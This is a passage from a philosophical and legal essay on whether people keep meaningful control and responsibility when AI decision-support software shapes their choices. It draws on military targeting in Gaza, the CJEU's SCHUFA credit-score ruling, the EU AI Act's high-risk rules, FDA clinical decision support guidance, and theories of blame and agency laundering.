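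The filtering test concerns people who score just below the threshold, about whom no analyst ever decides anything. The software did show the shopkeeper to the analyst, so the outcome for him depends on what happens after that.

The facts test is the most useful one at verification. It compares two cases with the same list entry, one in which the phone changed hands and one in which it did not. If the phone changed hands, an analyst who examines the underlying intelligence might discover that its movements changed completely last year, and reject the entry. An officer who listens only for a man's voice would refuse if he heard a woman, but the shopkeeper is a man, so the officer will approve the entry in both cases.

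Suppose the software lists 1,000 people as fighters and is wrong about 100 of them, in line with its alleged 90% accuracy. If ten of those 100 are women, checking only for sex removes them and leaves 90 mistakes among 990 names. If a fuller check catches 80 of the 100 mistakes and wrongly rejects 5% of the real fighters, it leaves 20 mistakes among 875 names. One officer could check the list for sex in under six hours at 20 seconds a name, while the fuller check, at an hour a name, would take 25 people a working week. In this example, the army could have had the better result with more staff and a few more days, so its commanders would have chosen to rush.

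Verification can also fail without time pressure. *Expedient or Reckless?* asks whether human vetting after a machine's initial assessment really differs from that assessment. If the analyst's file on the shopkeeper consists of the same phone records that produced his score, she can study it for an hour and find only what the software found. Her check is independent only if she has another source of information about him.

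A system's speed may itself cause the operator's haste. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* imagines a fighter pilot who supervises a drone and receives a rapid list of targets. In the rush, he misses that one of them is a mislabeled civilian aircraft. The paper adds that some existing weapon systems work so fast that their human controllers feel overwhelmed. An aid that sets the pace helps determine whether the operator deliberates at all, but this doesn't establish the joint reading, because the aid can determine which of her mechanisms operates without being part of that mechanism. Superiors who demand more targets have the same effect, and we don't count them as part of an officer's deciding mechanism.

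Tracking can filter the occasions for a strike, although it looks like the most innocent stage of targeting. The Conversation describes a system called "Where's Daddy?" that follows people to their family homes before an attack. By the function test, an alert that someone has arrived home is a descriptive output and an input to the decision. But an officer who receives alerts only when a man gets home will tend to strike him there, with his family around him, and will seldom consider striking while he is alone on the road. This filtering happens only because somebody chose to have the tracker report arrivals at home.

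By the time the commander sees the file, it may contain a name, a location and an estimate of how many civilians will die. Changing the output can change his decision, since he might approve a strike with three predicted civilian deaths and refuse one with thirty. His decision does less well on the facts test. If relatives have arrived since the estimate, thirty people may be in the house while the file still shows three, and he approves the strike. He exercises serious judgement in weighing the harm to civilians against the military gain, but he has no way of telling whether the man in the file is really a shopkeeper.

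So the process can involve much human judgement without anyone responding to the reason that should have stopped this strike. The software misread the phone, the hurried officer checked something else, and the commander considered a different matter. Adding approvals would help only if one of the additional people had the means and time to find out about the phone.

### Judgement elsewhere in the process

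A defender of hurried approvals can reply that most of the deliberation happens before the last few seconds. Commanders plan a campaign over weeks, lawyers review the kinds of target it may include, and rules of engagement fix in advance when a soldier may fire. An emergency doctor who follows a protocol in seconds similarly relies on the careful thought of the people who wrote it, and few people would think her care worse for that. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition also allows the relevant reasons to belong to commanders or legislators.

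Reporting from Gaza gives this reply some factual support. According to *‘A mass assassination factory’*, the army has files stating how many civilians an attack on a particular target is likely to kill, and people set the limits on how many deaths were acceptable. One source insisted that "nothing happens by accident", and that when a girl dies in her home, someone in the army has decided that her death was acceptable. Sources also described strikes that killed civilians because the army had located the target only roughly, to save a little work. If these allegations about human policy are true, people deliberated about much of the harm, whatever the software did.

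Deliberation beforehand can settle general matters, such as whether to strike junior fighters at home or how many errors to tolerate. A planner who knows that a list is wrong about one person in ten can decide whether that error rate is acceptable. But she doesn't know which names are wrong, so she can't take into account that the shopkeeper is one of the errors. Somebody has to check him individually, and she has left that to the people who check the list.

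That need not be a flaw in the plan. If the rules permit a strike only when three conditions hold, and an officer can check all three in 20 seconds, a quick approval may be as responsive as a slow one. An emergency protocol works like this when it tells the doctor which signs to look for and she has time to look. It is a flaw when the rules assume a check that there is no time to make. The IDF's directives require analysts to verify each target independently. If an officer had only 20 seconds, and nobody had verified the target before him, then nobody made the judgement that the directives rely on.

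The reply is therefore a better defence of the army's control than of the officer's. Earlier planning can put an operation under human control in the tracking sense but, like the transplant committee's priorities, it doesn't give guidance control to the person who applies it. To have guidance control, the officer needs enough time to respond to some of the reasons herself.

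## Legal tests for when a recommendation counts as the decision

A bank, employer or hospital can put a person at the end of an automated process and then say that she made the decision. Courts and regulators can't always accept this claim, because people's rights and companies' duties may depend on whether it is true. The main rules concern lending, hiring and medicine. The EU's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes, so it doesn't cover the watch officer's software.

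### The SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. It applies if there is a decision, the decision is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects on the person. On a narrow reading, a bank could avoid the article by having a clerk sign every refusal.

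The leading case is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), in which the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered a credit score. SCHUFA, a German company, calculates how likely people are to repay a loan and sends the scores to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but refused to disclose which factors it had used or how much each one counted, because it considered these trade secrets. It added that its contractual partners made the actual decisions.

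On this account, SCHUFA's score was an input and the bank made the decision. The CJEU nevertheless applied Article 22 to the score. The GDPR does not define "decision", but its preamble says that a decision "may include a measure", so the judges read the word broadly enough to cover the calculation of a score. Nobody disputed that the calculation was automated. To assess its effects, the judges relied on the German court's finding that a low score leads a bank to refuse a consumer's loan application "in almost all cases". They held that when a lender "draws strongly" on a score, so that it plays a "determining role" in granting credit, producing the score is itself an automated decision.

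The CJEU rejected the view that a credit score only prepares for the bank's decision, because this would leave a gap in the applicant's protection. Under that view, the credit agency would not owe her an explanation of the logic behind the score, since it would not have made an automated decision. The bank generally doesn't have the information to give her one.

Article 22 therefore prohibits such a score unless the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or the person has given explicit consent. The case went back to the court in Wiesbaden. The law firm Michalsons explains that the court had to decide whether German law contained a suitable exemption.

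In a 2025 judgment about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the CJEU ruled on what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles behind the result, and that a complex formula would not be enough. If the agency claims the details are trade secrets, it must give them to the supervisory authority or the court, which then weighs the competing interests.

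### How much reliance is enough

According to a 2023 post on Verfassungsblog, a legal blog, the conclusion that SCHUFA's score was a decision depends on a factual finding about what lenders do. Suppose SCHUFA sends the same score to two banks. One refuses everybody with a score that low. The other also looks at payslips and savings, and often lends anyway. The score then seems to be a decision at the first bank but not at the second, although the calculation is identical. Similarly, in Zeiser's example of the mole, the software's role depended on how the doctor used its output.

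The CJEU did not say how strong the reliance has to be, and a high refusal rate isn't enough to show strong reliance. Two clerks might each refuse 97 of 100 applicants with low scores. The first reads only the score. The second reads the whole file and usually finds the debts and missed payments that lowered the score. If somebody secretly replaced the low scores with high ones, the first clerk would refuse only three of the same applicants, while the second would still refuse 92. Assuming that a high score never causes a refusal, the low score changed the outcome for 94 of the first clerk's applicants and five of the second's.

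Both clerks refuse low scorers "in almost all cases", but only the first draws strongly on the score in any causal sense. To tell them apart, a court would need something like the output test, which changes the output and keeps the facts the same. The CJEU didn't have to tell them apart because it took the German court's description as given.

A lender may also rely on a score in one direction only. A bank might refuse nearly everyone below a threshold and consider everyone above it carefully. The score would then settle the refusals but not the approvals. The bank's staff could truthfully say they use their judgement every day, even though OQ would never have benefited from it.

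### Material influence in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose, classifies systems partly by the use their manufacturer intends. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as selecting job applicants, evaluating people's creditworthiness and assisting judges. A system intended for a listed use normally counts as high-risk and is subject to requirements for accuracy, documentation and human oversight. Article 6(3) makes an exception for systems that pose no significant risk of harm, including because they do not materially influence the outcome of decision-making.

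To use the exception, the company that supplies the system must show that it meets at least one of four conditions, which the law firms Wilson Sonsini and Addleshaw Goddard both summarise. Applied to Herbert's hiring software, they would cover a system that does one of the following:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting applications by date.
- It improves the result of a human activity that is already complete, such as the wording of an assessment Herbert has written.
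- It detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence those decisions without proper human review.
- It performs a preparatory task, such as translating applications.

According to Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026), a tool that organises the information in CVs so that recruiters can search it would be exempt. A tool that supports a recruiter's decision can be high-risk even though the recruiter makes it. Addleshaw Goddard adds that the exemptions should be read narrowly because they depart from rules that protect fundamental rights.

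The exception for "preparatory" tasks is not available for systems that carry out profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as her reliability or her performance at work. Credit scoring and ranking job applicants are both profiling. Suppliers of these systems therefore can't claim the exception or use it to revive the argument that SCHUFA lost, however little a bank or a recruiter relies on the results.

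Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), human involvement does not affect whether a system's purpose is on the high-risk list, because it does not change what the system is for. It can help show that the system's task is only procedural or preparatory, but a supplier can't escape the high-risk category simply by requiring a human to take part. Suppose a supplier divides a system into three modules, where one extracts an applicant's experience, another rates her cover letter and a third adds the two results together. The Commission would treat all three as one system if their joint output materially influences the decision.

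This resembles the joint reading, but it combines software only with other software. Herbert is not a component of the system, and the rule does not settle how his reasoning relates to the system. The guidelines are still a draft and are not binding. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reports in *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026) that the Commission plans to adopt a final version by the end of 2026.

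Under the EU AI Act, the supplier has to classify a system by its intended purpose before selling it, so recruitment software has the same legal status whether a recruiter uses it carefully or carelessly. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, by contrast, the status of SCHUFA's credit score depended on how lenders used it. Both laws can apply at once, so a credit score can be the output of a high-risk system under the AI Act and an automated decision under the GDPR.

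Article 14 of the AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to interpret the output, disregard or override it, and remain aware of automation bias, which the article names as a particular concern for systems that provide information or recommendations for human decisions. The requirement is sensible, but awareness may not help much, since the trained doctors in Pakistan still followed planted errors. The Act requires human oversight because a system is high-risk, so having an overseer does not take the system out of that category.

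Most of this does not apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, left Articles 6(3) and 14 unchanged but postponed the high-risk duties. These will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. Ranking software that a private employer uses before December 2027 will be exempt unless its design later changes significantly. Suppliers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

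### A basis the doctor can review

American law on medical software comes closer to testing how a professional reaches her decision. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device, so the Food and Drug Administration does not regulate it as one. To qualify, the software must meet four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or signals, must work with medical information, and must support or provide recommendations to a health professional. It must also be intended to let her independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them when she decides about a patient.

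The FDA revised its interpretation twice in January 2026. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) describes the 6 January version, which replaced guidance from 2022. The agency issued a corrected version, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), on 29 January, which is also non-binding.

To let a doctor review the basis of a recommendation, the FDA suggests that developers describe in plain language how the algorithm works, what data they used and how well it performed in studies. The software should also show her the relevant facts about the patient and flag any that are missing or unexpected. This applies even to proprietary software, so a developer that relied on trade secrecy, as SCHUFA did, couldn't expect to meet the criterion.

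Two of the FDA's examples show how demanding the independent review requirement is. A program that lists treatments for kidney failure by applying published guidelines, and shows how the patient's details match the guidelines' conditions, can qualify for the exclusion from the definition of a device. Another program ranks treatments for depression using a database of clinical studies. It shows the doctor what patient information it uses, but doesn't provide the full studies or identify those that best match her patient. The FDA treats it as a device because she can't independently review the basis for the ranking.

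Baum and colleagues wanted explanations to give the reasons for a recommendation. The depression program might do that by telling the doctor that a drug ranks highest because it worked well for women of her patient's age. But she still couldn't check whether the studies support this. The FDA's criterion requires the evidence as well as the reasons, which seems right if the doctor is supposed to rely mainly on her own judgement.

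The exclusion depends on what the software analyses as well as on how much the professional can review. Software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram is a device because it analyses an image, even though the radiologist can check every mark against that image. Congress and the FDA also had to consider which products are dangerous enough to need regulation.

### Urgent decisions

The FDA says that software intended for a critical, time-sensitive decision fails the review criterion because the doctor is unlikely to have enough time to review the basis for the software's recommendation. It adds that this lack of time also increases automation bias in urgent situations.

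Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that the FDA previously placed this limit under the criterion about supporting or providing recommendations. Moving it changed little in practice, since urgent software is still a device. But the new placement makes better sense, because advice to give a drug immediately is still advice, even if the doctor has no time to assess it. The correction of 29 January removed the remaining references to urgency from the discussion of the earlier criterion, although some of the FDA's examples still cite both criteria.

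Covington also notes that the FDA has not defined when a decision is time-critical. The FDA's examples give some idea. Software that predicts a patient's risk of future heart trouble from her weight, smoking history and blood tests can escape enforcement, but software that predicts her risk for the next 24 hours can't. The FDA also distinguishes recommendations about long-term back pain from those about back pain after an accident.

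These examples classify decisions by the urgency of the patient's condition, which is only a rough guide to how long the doctor has to think. A doctor warned that a patient may have a heart attack within a day might have half an hour to read the grounds for the prediction, while a doctor in a crowded clinic might have two minutes to choose a treatment for a chronic condition. The guidance assumes that professionals will have enough time for non-urgent uses, but an employer's appointment schedule can leave them too little.

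The FDA also generally treats software as a device if it gives one specific answer instead of a set of options. However, it does not intend to enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other requirements. This makes sense, because adding two bad treatments to a list wouldn't give the doctor more to decide. But she needs a way to check whether the other options are inappropriate, or the software will have made that judgment for her.

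### The criteria compared

| Criterion | Where it applies | What it examines | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree of reliance | Article 22 of the GDPR, as the CJEU reads it | How strongly a lender acts on a score | Whether the lender would have refused anyway |
| Material influence | Article 6(3) of the AI Act | The task the supplier intends the system to perform | How a particular person uses the output |
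| Reviewable basis | US exclusion for decision support software | Whether a professional can examine the grounds | Whether she does examine them |
| Time to review | The FDA's reading of the same exclusion | Whether the intended use is urgent | Whether a routine workload leaves enough time |

The criteria can disagree about the same system. The Copenhagen alerts for cardiac arrest came without grounds and concerned an emergency, so such a system would probably fail the American review criterion. Yet the dispatchers largely ignored the alerts, so a test of reliance would show very little. The kidney program shows all its grounds and leaves time to read them, but a tired doctor might still choose the first treatment on the list for every patient. She would then be relying on the program almost completely, yet it could still meet the review criterion, which depends on what the developer intends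 her to be able to do.

Reliance corresponds roughly to the output test and material influence to the function test. None of the legal criteria corresponds to the facts test, which is whether the operator would have decided differently if the facts had changed but the output had not. The review criterion comes closest, because a doctor who can see that the program has missed an allergy can respond to it. But the doctor might not respond, just as the watch officer might not use the button for refusing a strike.

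The CJEU, the Commission and the FDA agree with the philosophical argument on one point, that it isn't enough for a person to formally make the decision. The bank's power to lend despite a low score did not take SCHUFA outside Article 22, adding a recruiter does not by itself exempt a ranking system, and a doctor's final say does not by itself keep software from being a device. This agreement lends the argument only modest support, because lawmakers have a practical reason to distrust nominal human approval, which companies could otherwise use to avoid the rules.

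### Why the legal answer does not settle the moral one

The CJEU chose its reading of "decision" partly because the alternative would have left OQ with nobody to give her an explanation. If SCHUFA had given every bank a full account of its method, the bank could have explained the score to her, and that part of the court's argument would have been much weaker. But a clerk who never looked beyond the score would still have decided in exactly the same way. So a reason can support the legal finding without showing anything about the clerk's control over the refusal of OQ's application.

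The CJEU left room for the bank's refusal to count as a decision under Article 22 as well, and a law can attach duties to several steps in one process. The score can count as a decision even if no one at SCHUFA thought about OQ. The company used a statistical procedure that compared her with people who had similar characteristics. Calling the score a decision gives the company obligations towards her, but it doesn't establish guidance control, which requires an agent who acts from a mechanism of her own. Liability law separately determines whether the bank's refusal interrupts the causal chain between the score and any loss she suffered.

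Product rules are even less suited to settling the moral question. A regulator has to classify software before anyone uses it, and may reasonably regulate a whole category because some users will trust it too much. A radiologist who examines a mammogram thoroughly and rejects the software's mark has exercised her own judgement, even though the device is regulated. When high-risk duties begin to apply to hiring software in December 2027, a recruiter who has always accepted the top-ranked applicant will have the same control over her choices as she had the day before.

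The lenders' conduct in the SCHUFA case, like that of the fully deferential officer, is compatible with both readings. A defender of the joint reading might cite the judgment as evidence that reliance can make a score more than an input, but the evidence is that conduct, which predates the ruling.

The law can affect responsibility by changing what people know and can do. Once Article 14 applies, a recruiter may have software that makes its limits clear and lets her override a ranking, and she may have learned about automation bias. If she then rejects April without opening the application, she can't plausibly say she had no idea the ranking might be wrong. A colleague whose employer gave her the same ranking with no explanation, and 30 seconds for each applicant, could say so more justifiably, even if both used software in the same legal category.

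## Who is blameworthy on each answer

Blame for a wrongful strike also depends on what people knew and could do, and several people besides the watch officer contributed to hers. Suppose the family was driving home at dusk with a mattress and tent poles tied to the roof. The software misidentified the poles as a mounted weapon and displayed "hostile, strike recommended". Its designers had found in testing that it made this mistake with one in five loaded civilian vehicles at dusk, and they had told the ministry that bought it. The ministry left the warning out of the officers' training. The officer's commander, who was short of staff, told her to decide within 20 seconds. She looked at the video feed, saw something long on the roof, believed the label and approved the strike.

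Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, hold that a person is morally liable for an outcome only if she meets three conditions. She must have had a relevant duty, from her job or simply as a moral agent. Something she did or failed to do must be key to explaining what happened. And she must have had the capacities that responsibility requires, including access to the relevant information. In an example they take from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, a captain gets drunk and wrecks his ship. He had a duty to keep the ship safe, and his drinking explains the wreck, but he may have lacked the necessary capacity if he drank because of severe clinical anxiety.

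The officer, the commander, the ministry and the designers all had duties, and all contributed to the strike. The dispute is mostly about capacity. Rubel and colleagues count both ignorance and loss of control as failures of capacity, but the officer has a different excuse on each reading.

### The input reading

On the input reading, the officer used her own mechanism to weigh the label against the feed. She would have refused if she had seen a red cross or the label had been "protected", so we can suppose she had guidance control. That makes her a candidate for blame, but she can plead that she reasoned well from false information.

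In a chapter on civilian harm, Devitt (2023) argues that people are blameworthy only if they know the situation they are deciding about, are able to intervene and have real agency over the decision. Someone who was misinformed is not blameworthy unless she avoided learning the truth. The officer has a good excuse by this standard, because the ministry withheld the warning and she couldn't tell a pole from a gun barrel in 20 seconds.

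Her excuse would be much weaker if she had seen the software label three farm trucks "hostile" at dusk the week before and had told nobody. It would also fail if she had avoided zooming in because she didn't want to find a reason to refuse. Her ignorance excuses her only if it concerns what made the strike wrong. If the rules of engagement prohibited any strike so close to a village, her false belief about the poles would not excuse her.

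The others may be to blame for their own decisions. The commander chose the time limit, and that may have been wrong even though he didn't know about the fault. It depends largely on whether he could have found another officer or allowed another minute without endangering his soldiers.

The ministry is more blameworthy because it had the designers' report. Devitt distinguishes recklessness, in which someone foresees a harm and does nothing to prevent it, from negligence, in which someone fails to consider a probable harm. An official who read the warning and cut it to shorten the course was reckless, while one who never opened the report was negligent. Devitt also discusses the political scientist Neta Crawford's point that armies often classify civilian deaths as accidents when their own rules, procedures and training produced them. With an error rate of one in five, a wrongful strike was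 very likely sooner or later, although nobody could have predicted which family would die. Devitt treats military organisations as capable of bearing blame themselves but acknowledges that philosophers dispute this, and those who reject the idea can still blame the officials.

The designers resemble advisers who warned their client that their advice was unreliable in certain conditions. The warning clears them of much of the blame, unless they knew it would never reach the officers.

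### The joint reading

On the joint reading, the software was part of the mechanism that produced the approval, and that mechanism misclassified tent poles as a weapon. If Todd and Tognazzini are right that an agent must be able to recognise the sufficient reason actually present, the officer can plead that she lacked control. She can also plead lack of ownership, because she mistakenly believed, through no fault of her own, that she was deciding in a way that distinguished loaded cars from armed ones.

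Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven list familiar ways to lose each kind of capacity. Potent drugs, brain lesions and coercive threats can make a person's decisions unresponsive to reasons, while brainwashing and subliminal persuasion can leave her with a mechanism that isn't her own. A better comparison for the officer is a railway signalman who has gone colour-blind without knowing it and waves a train past a red light. He couldn't respond to the light and didn't know that he couldn't, so he has both excuses.

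The officer's plea that she lacked control can fail even on the joint reading. The software classifies four in five loaded vehicles correctly at dusk, and Fischer and Ravizza's standard allows some blind spots. If that accuracy makes the joint mechanism responsive enough, she had control. She could still plead ignorance, because responsibility has a separate knowledge condition.

She also can't assume that the software shaped her decision. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 Australian officer cadets short clips of an unknown person approaching friendly troops. The cadets controlled a simulated gun and could fire only if they positively identified hostile intent. Some clips had correct labels of the kind an AI system might produce, some had incorrect ones, and some had none. The labels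 made no statistically significant difference to whether the cadets decided correctly. In one set of clips, what the person was carrying made a large difference.

The cadets knew the labels might be wrong, and the labels identified objects without recommending a strike, so the result may not apply to the watch officer. The study could also have missed a small effect. Still, an inquiry would need some evidence that she relied on the software before accepting that the software had taken over part of her decision.

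She is not to blame if either excuse succeeds. But if she pleads ignorance, she admits that the decision was under her control and explains why it seemed right, whereas pleading lack of control means denying that she is a proper candidate for blame at all. If she lacks control over her approvals at dusk, she also can't take much credit for the correct ones.

| | Input reading | Joint reading | What would strengthen the case for blame |
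|---|---|---|---|
| Officer | Reasoned from false information | May have lacked control or ownership | She ignored signs that the software was failing |
| Commander | Gave her too little time to weigh the label | Left too little room for human judgement in the mechanism | He could safely have allowed more time |
| Ministry | Withheld a warning about an input | Gave her a mechanism she couldn't properly own | It read the warning and dropped it |
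| Designers | Gave advice that was sometimes wrong | Built part of the mechanism | They concealed the error or made it hard to find |

### The duty to check beforehand

An excuse that holds at the moment of approval may fail because of something the person did earlier. Van den Hoven has defended both sides of this. *How to be a responsible slave* (2009) describes his argument that people who work with expert information systems are "epistemically enslaved" and not morally responsible for the accidents they cause in that condition, and raises two objections to it. Taken alone, his claim seems too generous, since it would excuse an officer who had every chance to learn about the fault and never asked.

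But users also have what van den Hoven, in *Moral Responsibilities for Systems Development*, calls a "meta-task responsibility", a duty to make sure they will be able to fulfil their other duties. The pilot's duty to check his working environment before he enters it is one example. He should override his collision-avoidance system in some circumstances, such as when the other pilot is obviously overriding his own. If he could have discovered before take-off that the override was broken but didn't look, it is his own fault that he can't do what he ought to do.

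The officer's check might be to ask, before her first shift, when the software tends to go wrong. If she could have learned about the dusk error this way and didn't ask, her excuse fails on both readings, because she is at fault for her ignorance (her excuse on the input reading) and for her lack of control (her excuse on the joint reading).

Every pilot must rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics for some of this. If an inspector carelessly certifies a broken override and the pilot has no reason to doubt him, responsibility traces to the inspector. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that designers must not make the user's check impossible or unduly difficult. The designers of the targeting software told the ministry about the error, but they could also have made the console display a warning at dusk. If the officer could have learned of the error only from a confidential report she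 had never heard of, the designers share the blame for her failure to discover it.

Tracing works well for a drunk driver because he knows, when he starts drinking, that he will be dangerous on the road. An officer who has used dependable software throughout her career may have no comparable warning. It also matters whether a check would have helped. If the ministry would have refused to answer her questions, she was still wrong not to ask, but asking would not have changed the outcome for the family.

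People may be unable to perform a duty even when a procedure requires it. Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, lists what a general must consider before deploying an autonomous weapon, including the weapon's accuracy, the possible presence of civilians, whether the enemy could tamper with the software, and how well the operators have been trained. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite his list and conclude that we can't assume commanders will manage all this just because official procedures require it. A watch officer who has taken a two-day course can do much less than a general.

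### Whether her approval breaks the chain

The ministry and the designers might say that the officer's approval relieved them of responsibility, since she made the final choice. Hart and another legal philosopher, Tony Honoré, defended a principle that could support them. They held that a second person's "free, deliberate, and informed" intervention normally relieves the first actor of criminal responsibility, provided the second person intends to exploit the situation and is not acting in concert with the first.

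*Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021), an article on causation in English criminal law, describes how the House of Lords applied this principle to a man who had injected himself with a drug. The man's decision was voluntary and informed, so the court held that the defendant had not caused him to inject it.

The lawyer Glanville Williams, who also defended the principle, required the later actor to know fully what she is doing and to be free of pressure or stress that the first actor's conduct caused. The watch officer didn't have full knowledge, because she thought the poles were a weapon, and her commander's time limit put her under pressure. Her approval therefore meets neither requirement in his case, and he can't rely on it to clear him. The ministry and the designers didn't rush her, but her ignorance still counts against their relying on her approval. Her approval was deliberate only in the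 sense that she meant to strike, since she had hardly any time to deliberate.

The principle also fits poorly when people work together. It describes a second person who exploits a situation for her own purposes, whereas the officer used the software exactly as the ministry and her commander intended. For the designers, the ministry's decision to drop their warning looks more like an intervening act than the officer's approval does, because the official who made that decision knew about the fault and had plenty of time to think.

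The philosopher Joel Feinberg thought Hart and Honoré were wrong to focus on whether an intervening act is voluntary. He held that the more a person's behaviour is to be expected, whether voluntary or not, the less likely it is to break the causal connection between an earlier act and a harm. *Novus Actus and Beyond* recommends this approach, partly because Hart and Honoré's formula doesn't fit many decided cases.

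Feinberg's view is worse for the ministry, which bought the software so that officers would act on its labels. If officers regularly approve strikes on wrongly labelled vehicles even when they have ten minutes to think, the ministry can expect this, and an officer's approval wouldn't clear it, whether calm or hurried. It would be different if an officer saw children on the feed and approved the strike out of revenge, because the ministry couldn't have expected that and the wrong label would explain very little of what she did.

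An earlier person may remain responsible even when a later one acts wrongly. The article discusses a police officer who fires at a suspect using a hostage as a shield and kills the hostage. The officer can be liable for negligence in a civil court, yet his shot need not break the causal chain between the suspect's conduct and the death. These rules of English law don't prove anything about moral blame, but they seem right here. Any carelessness by the watch officer is no reason to blame the official who withheld the warning any less.

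On the joint reading, the software's work was part of the deciding, so it is harder even to describe her approval as coming between that work and the decision. But the ministry's decision to drop the warning still came between the designers' work and the strike, so the designers could cite it in their defense on either reading.

### Designers as advisers, accomplices and contributors

On the input reading, the designers seem like people who advise on or assist with someone else's act. Criminal law has special rules for accomplices, who help or encourage another person to commit a crime. Comparing the designers to accomplices is awkward if the officer has a good excuse, since it is then unclear whose wrongdoing they joined. It is also awkward because they didn't want the family to die. A designer would be more like an accomplice if he knew that the army wanted to bomb families in their homes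 and lowered the threshold for "hostile" to help it do so.

Most designers of AI decision support resemble the people who compile a hospital's dosing table. Both give advice about thousands of cases they will never see, and both owe their users accuracy and a clear statement of the limits of that advice.

On the joint reading, the designers built part of the process by which the officer decided. This doesn't give them guidance control of the strike, because they weren't the ones acting. They controlled their own decisions, such as where to set the threshold and when to release the software, and they can be blamed only for those.

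The designers' duties may still differ between the two readings. An adviser who honestly reports how often he is wrong has done most of what we expect of him. Someone who supplies part of a deciding mechanism should also find out whether the whole mechanism works, which would mean testing the software with tired officers who have 20 seconds to respond. A defender of the input reading can ask for the same tests, on the grounds that good advisers consider how people will use their advice. The joint reading only makes it harder for the designers to claim that what happens at the console is not their concern.

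### Agency laundering

After the strike, the ministry has an obvious motive for describing the software as mere support. Rubel and colleagues use the term "agency laundering" for a way of avoiding responsibility that such a description can serve. On their definition, someone launders her agency if all of the following are true:

1. She is morally responsible with respect to some domain.
2. She ensures that another process, person or entity has some causal responsibility in that domain.
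3. She attributes morally relevant qualities to what it does, such as neutrality or reliability.
4. She thereby obscures the scope of her own causal responsibility.
5. As a result, she fails to account adequately for events for which she is morally responsible.

Their simplest example of agency laundering is a university department chair who has the power to abolish a subject but doesn't want to face his colleagues' anger. He gives the question to a committee of people who he knows want to abolish it, and when colleagues complain, he says it was the committee's decision. Another chair might give the question to a committee because he believes in democratic government. Even if he could predict the result, he isn't laundering his agency, because he only has to explain why he delegated the decision.

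In one of the real cases of laundering that Rubel and colleagues discuss, Houston's school district used a statistical system called EVAAS to identify ineffective teachers and dismiss them. The district defended EVAAS as a reliable measure of students' progress. Rubel and colleagues reply that a student's progress is different from a teacher's contribution to it, so the district gave the dismissed teachers a faulty account of why they had lost their jobs.

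They add that a human in the loop can serve the same purpose as software. Suppose the ministry announces that a trained officer approved every strike. The statement is true, but it implies that the officer used independent judgement, and it draws attention away from the missing warning and the 20-second limit. If the ministry offers it as a full explanation of the family's death, it meets all five conditions. The officer then becomes what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", absorbing blame that belongs higher up. Devitt calls such people "cooked apples", meaning good soldiers whose organisations have put them in an untenable position.

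Devitt finds a similar tendency in 2023 marketing for a military AI platform from the American company Palantir. The company emphasised that the platform kept a secure record of what operators did, but its public material did not explain how an operator could verify information from the platform's language model. Such a record would show that the watch officer pressed "approve", but not whether she could have discovered the mistake.

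Other people have reasons to exaggerate the software's role. Dobos and colleagues describe "moral buffering", in which people protect themselves from guilt by letting a machine share the burden of a decision. An officer who did this might sincerely say that the software decided. A manufacturer might claim that nobody could have predicted what such a complex system would do, and that this creates a responsibility gap. Rubel and colleagues point out that this claim can be a form of laundering.

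These motives are a reason to be suspicious of what people say after a strike, but they don't show which reading is correct. The ministry may be right that the software was only an input and still be using that fact to avoid questions about the training course.

An organisation can also use a decision aid without laundering its agency. In the *Loomis* case, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a computer-generated risk score when sentencing, but required them to have independent factors to support its use. Rubel and colleagues think this avoids laundering because the judge remains responsible for explaining the sentence. They admit that a judge might make up reasons to fit the score. The ministry could similarly require the watch officer to record her own grounds for each strike, but she might write "weapon on roof" only because she already believed the label.

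### Whether the boundary matters for blame

One could object that we can assign blame without knowing where the officer's deciding mechanism ends. She had a duty to look carefully, her commander to give her time, the ministry to pass on the warning, and the designers to report the fault. We can blame whoever didn't take reasonable care, and they seem to be the same people on either reading.

This is good advice for most inquiries because it identifies the ministry's failure quickly, without any theory of mechanisms. But it works only if we keep blame separate from legal liability. In Hart's example, the drunken captain's employer has to pay for the losses, but that alone doesn't show the employer did anything wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on causation in the law draws a related distinction between legal responsibility and liability, treating the first as a condition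 of the second. A law that made the ministry pay for every wrongful strike might be excellent, but it wouldn't settle who deserved blame.

Duties of care also depend on what people can do. Before we say the officer should have recognised the tent poles, we need to know whether she could have. That depends partly on whether we are asking about her alone, with a grainy feed and 20 seconds, or about her and the software together.

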